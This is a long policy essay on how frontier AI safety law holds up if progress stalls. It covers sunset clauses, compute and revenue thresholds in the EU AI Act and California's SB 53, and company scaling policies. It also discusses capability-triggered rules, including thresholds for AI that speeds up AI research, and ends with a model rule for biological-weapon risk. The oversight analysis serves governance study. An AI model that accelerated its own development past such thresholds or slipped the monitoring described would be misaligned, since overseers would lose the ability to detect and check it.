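The history of internet taxes suggests that AI developers would probably win a vote to extend a temporary federal override of state AI laws. In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. The industry liked the ban, and Congress kept extending it until making it permanent in 2016. States also lose the capacity to enforce their laws while an override is in force. If one covered California's SB 53, the officials who receive incident reports under that law might have moved to other jobs by the time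 the override expired.

If the federal safety provisions expired before the override of state law, or Congress extended only the override, developers might face neither state nor federal rules. A drafter could prevent this by letting the override last only while the federal rules are in force and somebody is enforcing them.

A separate Obernolte bill, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would put the federal AI testing centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. When a funding authorisation like this expires, the effect is much less drastic than a sunset. The authorisation for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, ran out in 2013, but Congress kept funding the agency for years afterwards. By contrast, the chemical programme lost its legal power to regulate, so its inspectors had nothing left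 to enforce.

The European Union's AI Act has scheduled reviews instead of a sunset clause. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the European Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, and propose amendments if needed. If it finds nothing to change, or misses the deadline, the Act stays in force. The Commission's power to update certain technical parts lasts five years at a time, but it renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the national governments object.

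Coffee thinks European rules erode more slowly than American ones because no single party can win control of the whole EU. The AI Act only partly fits this view. The EU delayed the Act's rules on high-risk uses years before the first full evaluation was due, so a schedule of reviews does not stop politicians from reopening a law early. But the Commission needed the agreement of the Parliament and the national governments to make the change.

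### Which parts should expire

Exemptions and overrides are the best candidates for expiry, because the ordinary law returns if legislators forget to renew them. Other strong candidates are powers that people accept only because of an emergency, such as a power to order a company to stop training a model, and costly duties that rest on a single forecast. If legislators imposed a duty because they expected models to gain some ability by 2030, it would be fair to require them to vote on it again in 2031.

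Detailed technical requirements also go out of date, but they can expire without ending the law behind them. Romano suggests keeping the statute but ending an agency's regulations after five years unless independent analysis finds them worth their cost. Congress would then vote on the agency's decision. AI safety legislation would do better to omit that vote, because a single senator could again block the decision.

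Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the regulator's power to demand information should be permanent, with reviews. They cost little in quiet years and become more valuable the longer they run without a break. A gap in incident reports during a stall would leave regulators with nothing to compare the next generation of models against. Rules that require companies to invest also need to last a long time. Murray said her agency had always asked for long renewals so that plants could plan their security budgets years ahead. A developer would likewise struggle to justify an expensive system to protect its models from theft if the duty might expire in three years.

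Legislators sometimes have to accept an expiry date to get a law passed, as supporters of the assault weapons ban did, but they can still reduce the harm. Texas gives an agency that has lost its renewal up to a year to wind down, which leaves time to correct a mistake. A renewal is less likely to get caught in a shutdown if it falls in a different month from the budget deadline. Breyer proposed that Congress guarantee a vote on each programme by a fixed date, and let the programme continue if the vote produced no decision. Under that rule, the law that 55 senators supported in the earlier example would have stayed in force after a debate with the 45 who opposed it.

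## Do compute thresholds survive a slowdown?

A law with no expiry date can still stop working if the number that determines whom it covers becomes outdated. In AI safety law, that number is usually a compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but they don't know what the model can do until it exists.

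### What the laws require

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it sets no revenue threshold. The count includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

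The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Every developer of such a model must publish a short description with each release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

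Developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company. The law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to this group, so smaller frontier developers have obligations but face no fine for ignoring them.

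New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds Illinois to the states that have enacted this kind of oversight.

### How a line goes out of date

Training methods improve, so a model of a given ability needs less computation to train each year. If the amount falls by a factor of g every year, a model that needs C today will need C/gᵗ after t years. It will drop below a legal threshold L after ln(C/L) / ln(g) years.

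*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that e is about six. According to Epoch AI, researchers arrive at such a figure by comparing models' scores on an index like Epoch AI's own with the computation behind each model. They then estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better methods. Earlier work on language models up to 2023 found a factor closer to three. The table applies both rates to a model that needs exactly 10²⁶ FLOP today.

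| Years from now | FLOP needed if e = 3 | FLOP needed if e = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the sixfold rate, it would take about 15 months before a developer could match a model trained today at California's compute threshold while staying below the EU's. At the threefold rate, it would take about 25 months.

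The formula is only a rough guide. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so an efficiency gain measured on the largest runs may be smaller for a company using a hundredth of the computation. The estimate also concerns average ability across many tests, and skill at a particular dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen, may not follow the average.

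### Most Claude models are already below 10²⁶

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. A forum post the next day in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts.

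Most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53, although capability progress has not slowed. The law does not require Anthropic to publish a description of these models when it releases them, apply its safety framework to them, or report incidents that involve them. It only encourages incident reports about models below the compute threshold.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum post, guesses that its largest models, Fable and Mythos, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that several of the mid-sized Opus models took less. SB 53 counts any company that "has trained" a frontier model as a frontier developer, so a company seems to keep that status even if all its later models fall below the threshold. The whistleblower rules then protect its safety staff when they report dangers from any of its general-purpose models.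 Those rules would survive a drop in training compute better than the rest of the law.

California has lost little so far, because the leading developers publish safety reports voluntarily. But a company that needed to save money could stop publishing them for a model below SB 53's compute threshold without breaking the law. The EU's lower threshold still covers any Claude model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan's figures apply only to Anthropic, and other leading developers may use more computation.

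His disclosure also raises doubts about the sixfold estimate, because researchers have to guess how much compute was used to train most recent models. If they overestimated newer models more than older ones, training methods have improved faster than they thought, and legal compute thresholds are going out of date faster too.

### Three kinds of slowdown

In the first kind of slowdown, investors stop funding ever larger training runs but researchers keep finding better methods. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. If a market correction froze one developer's training runs at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP while methods kept improving at the sixfold rate, its model a year later would be as capable as one that takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. After two years, the equivalent would be 1.8 ×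 10²⁷ FLOP. California would not treat either as a frontier model, because each would still be trained with only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and legislators who read that investment was falling would have little reason to check.

Methods would probably improve more slowly in those years, because researchers need chips for their experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But even at the threefold rate, the frozen developer would pass the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP within eight months.

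The same thing could happen in a true capability stall, if the best models stopped improving while other companies learned to reproduce them with less compute. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that methods developed since would cut that to about 10²⁶. After another year of such gains, a company could train an equally capable model with compute well below California's threshold.

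In the second kind of slowdown, training methods stop improving while companies keep spending. A fixed threshold works best in this case, because 10²⁶ FLOP would produce roughly the same ability in 2030 as in 2026. Its current errors would also persist, so models like the stronger Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would remain uncovered.

The methods used to improve models might also change. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that AI laws assumed progress would come from putting more data and computation into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. He thought this route might be ending as companies turned to reasoning models. Curves published by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that pretraining has continued to improve since then. But he was right that the new route weakens the thresholds.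 A model can solve harder problems if it has longer to think, and neither the EU nor California counts the computation it uses when answering a question.

In the third kind of slowdown, spending and methods both stall but chips get cheaper. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, set a cost threshold of $100 million alongside a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If a 10²⁶ FLOP training run cost $100 million today and the price of computation fell by 30% a year, the run would cost about $17 million after five years and under $3 million after ten. Universities and startups would cross the compute threshold by repeating training runs that large companies had done a decade earlier.

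Small developers would then have a good argument against the rules, much as regional banks did before Congress raised its $50 billion threshold in 2018. Some people already make this argument. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, criticized a bill in a post and said Anthropic wrote it. The bill would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, and Sacks said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

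Whether the small developers would be right depends on what models could do when progress stopped. A university that trains a model in 2034 as good as the best of 2026 adds no danger if those models are harmless, but if they can help someone make a biological weapon, each extra developer with weak security adds to the risk. California's legislators included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

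### The revenue line in a crash

In that third slowdown, SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt most small developers from the heavier duties. A California Assembly committee added the threshold in July 2025, at $100 million, to avoid overburdening startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million.

A market correction is very unlikely to drop a leading developer below the revenue threshold. OpenAI's revenue, about $50 billion a year, would have to fall by 99%. Google and Meta take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly from advertising. The threshold is based on the previous year's revenue, so a company whose sales collapsed in 2027 would keep its heavier duties through 2028.

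But a crash could move a model to an owner with fewer duties. A large company might sell its AI laboratory, and the company's revenue would then no longer count as the laboratory's. A bankrupt developer might sell only its models. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, so on a literal reading a buyer that had never trained one would have no duties. A court might reject that reading, but legislators could remove the doubt by applying the duties to anyone who acquires a frontier model.

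The revenue threshold already misses well-funded companies that have no sales. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without offering a product. Such a company could train a frontier model and have only the lighter duties.

### SB 1047 and DeepSeek

SB 1047 contained the best example of a threshold that would have gone out of date almost immediately. The bill would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. When Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, one of his objections was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

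DeepSeek released its V3 model that December and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model on several tests of mathematics and programming, four months after that model's release. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the price of its chips. Outside estimates put the run's compute at around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold and a third of the EU's.

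According to the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, the bill would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027. The agency could have lowered the computing requirement, but the $100 million cost requirement was part of the statute and would have changed only with inflation, so V3 would still have fallen outside the law.

A cost threshold goes out of date faster than a compute threshold because it is affected by cheaper chips as well as better methods. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and chip prices fall 30% a year, a capability that costs $100 million to train this year would cost about $12 million next year and $1.4 million the year after.

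Supporters of thresholds could answer that DeepSeek was copying a kind of model that OpenAI had already shown to be possible. OpenAI also accused it of training on the output of OpenAI's models. On this view, a threshold only has to catch the first developer to reach a dangerous ability, which gives everyone else time to prepare before cheaper copies appear. Nobody showed that R1 itself could help cause a catastrophe. But Kaplan's disclosure weakens this defence, because some of the Claude models that took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train advanced the frontier.

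The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025, apparently in response to DeepSeek, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

### Other places to draw the line

A relative threshold covers any model trained with, for example, at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest model so far. It suits the third kind of slowdown better than a fixed threshold does, provided that the largest companies still buy more computation as it gets cheaper. The threshold would then rise with the size of their training runs and would not cover small developers.

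When methods are improving, a relative line performs as badly as a fixed one or worse. If spending froze, someone could match today's largest model from below the line after 15 months, as in the table. If the largest runs instead grew fourfold a year, it would take under nine months, because the line would rise while the computation needed for a given ability fell. A relative line identifies the leading companies, but it can stop covering a model that is still dangerous because a rival has built a bigger one.

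A relative threshold is also hard to apply. Developers seldom publish how much computation they used, and Kaplan's figures surprised well-informed outsiders. A company could not be sure before training whether the law would cover its model, because a competitor might release a larger one first.

Legislators can instead regulate companies, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They suggested a line based on how much a company spends on AI research and development. Once a company crossed it, its duties could cover everything it builds, including an efficient model that took little computation. A company-based line would cope best with the first kind of slowdown. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to You, so even a 90% cut would leave it spending about $4 billion a year. Legislators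 could set the line at $1 billion a year, and the company would still be well above it.

But a spending threshold misses small companies that use cheap methods, and the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen far below $1 billion. It might also cover a large company that spends heavily on AI for sorting parcels. Legislators can address the second problem by covering only companies that have both a high budget and a general-purpose model.

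Another option is to measure what training has achieved. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. A developer could not get around a limit on loss by pretraining more efficiently. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but warned that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what models learn through reinforcement learning, which includes much of what makes them useful. A law could also depend directly on dangerous abilities, as capability-triggered rules do.

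### Who can move the lines

Any fixed compute threshold will need changing, and experience with other technologies supports this. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law about digital copies of music. Congress wrote it for dedicated recording machines, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. In 1999 a court ruled that an early portable MP3 player fell outside the law because it copied its music from a computer. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should build expertise and flexible powers instead of detailed rules, though they admit that most of their proposals would become redundant if AI progress levelled off for good.

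The European Commission has such a power. The AI Act requires it to amend the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within three months, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can therefore lower the threshold in the first kind of slowdown and raise it in the third without a new law.

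The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's test results and its number of business users, so the Commission could have considered R1. Caputo doubts that it will use this power widely, because officials with few staff need a clear cut-off to decide which models to examine. They would probably have even fewer staff during a stall.

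SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. If a federal law defines these terms, the department must follow the federal definition as far as that suits the purposes of SB 53. The Legislature would have to pass a bill to make any change. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to a California Assembly analysis.

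*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 but says the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of the frontier. Updating it is likely to be easier now than in a stall, because public concern about AI is high and Kaplan's disclosure gives the department a strong reason to recommend a lower threshold. The Governor of California's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

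After two quiet years, legislators acting on the same recommendation would have to extend a law that seemed less necessary than when they passed it. Companies would lobby against the extension, and if the Legislature did nothing, the threshold would stay at 10²⁶. An advisory review protects a law from hasty repeal but does little to keep it up to date.

An agency that can change the compute threshold by itself would avoid this problem, but it could also use that power to weaken the law. The Federal Reserve raised its own threshold for large-bank supervision in 2018, and a governor who disliked SB 53 could appoint officials who set the compute threshold so high that no model crossed it. Agencies can also be slow to set thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order included temporary compute thresholds, which the Commerce Department was supposed to replace with its own. The department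 had not finished when President Trump revoked the order fifteen months later.

California could reduce both risks by letting the Department of Technology change the threshold only within limits, for example between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and requiring it to publish its evidence each time. The department could then respond to cheaper training even when few legislators were interested, and a hostile governor could not use the department to raise the threshold above today's level. The Legislature could still overrule it with a new law.

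## Can capability-triggered rules lie dormant and still work?

A compute threshold imposes duties on a developer before anyone knows what the new model can do. A capability-triggered rule, also called an if-then rule, takes effect only when testers find that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Until then, it requires little more than testing. Such a rule could remain in place through years of flat progress, but someone would still need to know how to apply it when progress resumed.

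### The parts of the rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the latest edition of a voluntary policy that the company first published in 2023. It contains most of what a complete rule needs:

1. A dangerous ability. One of the four on Anthropic's list is giving people with an undergraduate science education significant help in making and using chemical or biological weapons.
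2. A test that detects the ability, such as a trial that compares how far amateurs get with and without the model.
3. A warning margin, so that testers raise the alarm before a model reaches the dangerous level.
4. Someone who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment and report it to the board.
5. A consequence, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model.
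6. A way to switch the safeguards off. Anthropic has no general procedure for this. It promises to keep its safeguards against amateur weapon-makers at least as strong as they are now.

The amount of warning a safety margin gives depends heavily on the pace of progress. Anthropic's early policy used a sixfold margin, measured in effective computation, which counts better training methods as well as more computing. A footnote to the current policy gives an example in which computation and efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective computation grows ninefold. At that pace, a sixfold margin would last ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.8 years, or about ten months. If the pace doubled, effective computation would grow 81-fold a year and the margin would last five months. In a stall with growth of 1.5-fold a year, it would last more than four years. Routine tests every six months, the interval Anthropic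 adopted in 2024, would be more than frequent enough in the stall but, on their own, too infrequent in a fast rebound.

### Why it suits a stall

Anthropic wrote its first policy to deal with risks that did not exist yet but might emerge quickly. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares the tests in such a scheme to tripwires, because nobody has to predict when a model will reach the threshold. If no model gains the dangerous ability by 2030, opponents cannot point to a failed prediction, and companies will have paid only for testing. Developers would also find it hard to call such a rule unfair, because it restricts only models that have shown the ability.

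Drafters of capability-triggered rules still have to guess which dangers to list, and some thresholds are already active. Anthropic has applied its stricter safeguards against amateur weapon-makers since May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that its models had crossed the relevant capability threshold. A stall in progress would not remove that danger, so the safeguards would have to continue, at some cost, while people lost interest in the reason for them.

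### Company frameworks

Anthropic weakened its if-then rule in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The third version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone.

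Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements by itself. On the last point, the research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also said that stopping while less careful developers carried on could leave the world less safe.

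Biology was the main example of an unclear result. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. A commenter on his post replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy was an explicit commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Oxford research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company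 won't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. OpenAI's April 2025 version has two levels, High and Critical. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its rules. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests to catch models approaching them. The third version of its framework, from September 2025, added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

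### What the law adds

California and the EU have turned parts of these frameworks into legal duties, but companies still choose most of the thresholds. California's SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer can later weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

The EU's Code of Practice (2025) goes further by requiring developers that sign it to define, for each serious risk, measurable levels of danger based mainly on what models can do, including at least one level that their model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties bind everyone they cover, and developers that don't sign must show another way of meeting them.

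| Instrument | Who sets the thresholds | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company | No |
| SB 53 | The company | Yes, but the company can revise its framework |
| EU Code of Practice | The company, following the Code's method | Voluntary to sign; the duties behind it carry fines |

The Code also requires developers to estimate when their models will pass the highest level reached so far, which brings back the forecasting that if-then rules are designed to avoid. If progress stalled, critics could cite the missed dates.

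A company's most ambitious promises can be ones the law doesn't require. Anthropic meets state and EU requirements through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

### Rewriting the line

Companies may redefine a threshold as their models approach it. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its security standard, it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only those working for a foreign state. Anthropic (2026) also lists changes to the definitions of two thresholds, one for AI that speeds up AI research in April 2026 and one for new biological weapons in May. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the companies, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

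Some changes correct mistakes. Before April, readers could take the AI research threshold to mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Companies also need to be able to drop a badly chosen threshold. Mowshowitz expects them to redefine a threshold if a harmless model crosses it, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. A law could allow corrections but forbid applying them to a model already under review.

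### Disputes over whether a model has crossed

Developers' capability thresholds differ substantially, and Mengesha and colleagues find that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that one has been crossed. The clearest test so far concerns AI's contribution to AI research. Anthropic counts this threshold as crossed if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal pace and AI's contribution is plausibly a large part of the reason. A doubling that came only from more staff or computing power would not count.

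METR has disputed Anthropic's evidence on this question twice. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's next report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR worked out a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the line. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

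On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and not on any current one. It did so in a filing to investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's policy page. The public cannot check the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic also had the right to veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although it removed nothing.

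The softer policy may have made this declaration easier. Under a strict rule, a company that admits to crossing a line has to stop or pay for safeguards it may not be able to build, which gives it a reason to say that the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's current plan for this threshold consists of security research, closer monitoring, alignment tests and reports. The plan does not include a pause, and the policy requires delay only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. On 30 November the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but it could end that pause at any time.

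Disagreement about a threshold can also stop several parties from acting together. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* cites experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they did not know exactly where the danger began, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. One remedy is to require safeguards whenever a company cannot rule out that a threshold has been crossed, as Anthropic did with its own safeguards in 2025. This makes false alarms more likely, so it works only if companies can afford the safeguards and there is a quick way to lift them.

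### Quiet years and sudden ones

If a rule goes unused for five years, there may be nobody left who knows how to use it. Mengesha argues that without constant investment, monitoring systems decay into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 powers that governments might need in an AI crisis, such as forcing a company to shut down a model. They judged that in the vast majority of cases a government could not use the power in time without preparing beforehand. The result is only suggestive, because the team did the ratings itself and rated each case at most twice.

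Other fields usually keep dormant rules working by running drills, which are cheap. Drills also give a few officials and company staff a continuing reason to care about the rule, though this protects it much less than a paying customer would.

If progress rebounds, a single training run might take a model past several thresholds while officials are still arguing about the first. Anthropic has acknowledged to investors that it previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Letting a threshold depend on expected progress, as Anthropic does, gives more time, but it again relies on forecasts, which outsiders have to be able to see. A more robust approach is to require testing before a company uses a model widely internally, as well as before release.

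### A trigger that today's models may already meet

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI far more capable than people and any system with traits on a list of "precursors". *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would make today's AI illegal.

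If that reading is right, the bill contains a ban rather than an if-then rule, because its condition is already met. Its sponsors might not mind, since they want a pause now. But they would have to justify the ban by what AI may become, and a stall in progress would weaken that argument each year it lasted. In the meantime the law would cover ordinary products, as the ban on supersonic flight covered quiet aircraft as well as loud ones.

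The sponsors do have a reason to look at early signs, because nobody can safely build a superintelligence to see whether it is dangerous. Any useful test has to detect something that comes before it. Such a sign could trigger closer inspection, with the ban reserved for a later threshold.

Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This ban has a similar drafting problem. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that AI is already speeding up its research, so a ban on any AI that helps to build AI would apply at once. A drafter has to choose a degree, such as a doubling of the pace, and somebody then has to rule on borderline cases such as 1.97. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), includes speed limits against full recursive self-improvement among its five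 principles for legislation. A speed limit would restrict nobody during a stall and would apply again in a rebound, provided that someone was still measuring the speed.

### Settling changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a working procedure for agreeing on changes to medical devices in advance. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). A maker normally needs a new review before making a significant change to a device, but since December 2022 the law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device.

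A typical plan has three parts. The maker describes its intended changes, such as retraining a program that reads chest scans to work with another brand of scanner. It explains how it will make and test each change, including the pass mark. It also assesses the benefits and risks. If an update passes, the maker can release it without a new application. An update that fails cannot be released under the plan, and a change outside the plan needs the ordinary review.

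Agreeing on tests in advance would suit a period when AI progress stalls, since most updates would be small. Those updates could go ahead if they passed the tests, while an unexpected jump in capability would get a full review. Because both sides accept the pass mark before either knows the result, neither can easily accuse the other of moving it.

The FDA has more leverage than AI regulators do. Makers cannot sell a device that needs authorisation until the FDA grants it, so they have good reason to propose a plan. AI developers mostly don't need permission to release a model. Medical programs also do one defined job, and the FDA had authorised no device based on generative AI, so its experience does not show how to write a plan for a system that can attempt almost anything.

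### A model rule

The following rule concerns new biological weapons, a danger for which Anthropic also has a threshold. A national testing agency would apply it.

1. **Ability.** The rule covers any model that could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design a new biological weapon.
2. **Test.** Developers give each new model a quick test, written by the agency, before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. Once any model has crossed the line, every later model that does as well on general tests must take the quick test too, however little it cost to train.
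3. **Warning.** If a model scores at least half as well as the specialists, its developer tells the agency within three days and prepares the safeguards. The agency starts a full trial, in which trained biologists attempt harmless problems of similar difficulty with and without the model.
4. **Decision.** The agency's director decides within 60 days whether the evidence rules out a crossing. The developer holds back the model until then, unless it applies the safeguards.
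5. **Default.** If the director has not decided by the deadline, the safeguards apply.
6. **Safeguards.** The developer blocks dangerous requests, checks the identity of researchers who need an exception, protects the model from theft and does not publish it for download.
7. **Loosening.** The developer can ask the director at any time to lift the safeguards. The director must do so if the full trial shows that the model falls short, or if new defences have removed the danger. If the director gives no answer within 90 days, a standing panel of outside scientists decides.
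8. **Drill.** Once a year the agency sends each developer an invented test result, and both sides rehearse everything up to a signed decision. The agency publishes how long it took.
9. **Revision.** The director can change the tests and the warning line each year and must publish the reasons. A change does not affect a model already under review.

The most important part of this design is the default, meaning what happens if no one acts. The two-year clause on seabed mining set a deadline but left governments arguing about what followed if they missed it. This design specifies the result of inaction in advance, and an outside panel prevents the director from keeping needless safeguards in place by never answering.

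Mengesha also suggests adding a bond that a developer would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Regulators would do best to collect such bonds while companies have money.

**Scenario A: progress and money continue.** The agency would be busy because companies release new models every few weeks. If reviews piled up, the default would apply safeguards to models that might not need them, which would give developers a reason to ask legislators for a bigger agency. The quick test would become less useful as models improved, so the director would need to replace it every year.

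In Scenario B, progress continues but developers have less money. A developer short of cash might dismiss the people who run its tests, but the annual drill would reveal this before a real emergency did. Companies would complain about lost sales, but the safeguards block a narrow set of requests that most customers never make. The agency should pay for full trials from fees it collected earlier, because a nearly bankrupt company could not. The rule should also bind anyone who buys a model.

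In Scenario C, progress stalls for good. If no model had reached the warning line, each developer would pay only for a quick test of each new model and one drill a year, so repeal would save very little. If models had already crossed the line, the second clause would cover the cheap copies that smaller companies built later. Vaccines or better screening of DNA orders might eventually reduce the danger enough for the director to lift the safeguards. A fair version of the rule would cut the drills to one every three years after a long period with no model near the line.

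In Scenario D, progress stalls and then rebounds. A new model might go from well below the warning line to well past the danger line in one training run. The developer would discover this before using the model widely, and could not release it without safeguards for up to 60 days or until the director decided. If the model also crossed the lines for hacking or AI research in the same month, similar rules for those dangers would hold it back before the director had reviewed each case.

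The rule would still fail in D if the quick test missed the ability. A test written before the stall might not suit a new kind of system, and its questions might have leaked into the training data. The rule would also come too late if somebody stole the model before the developer tested it.

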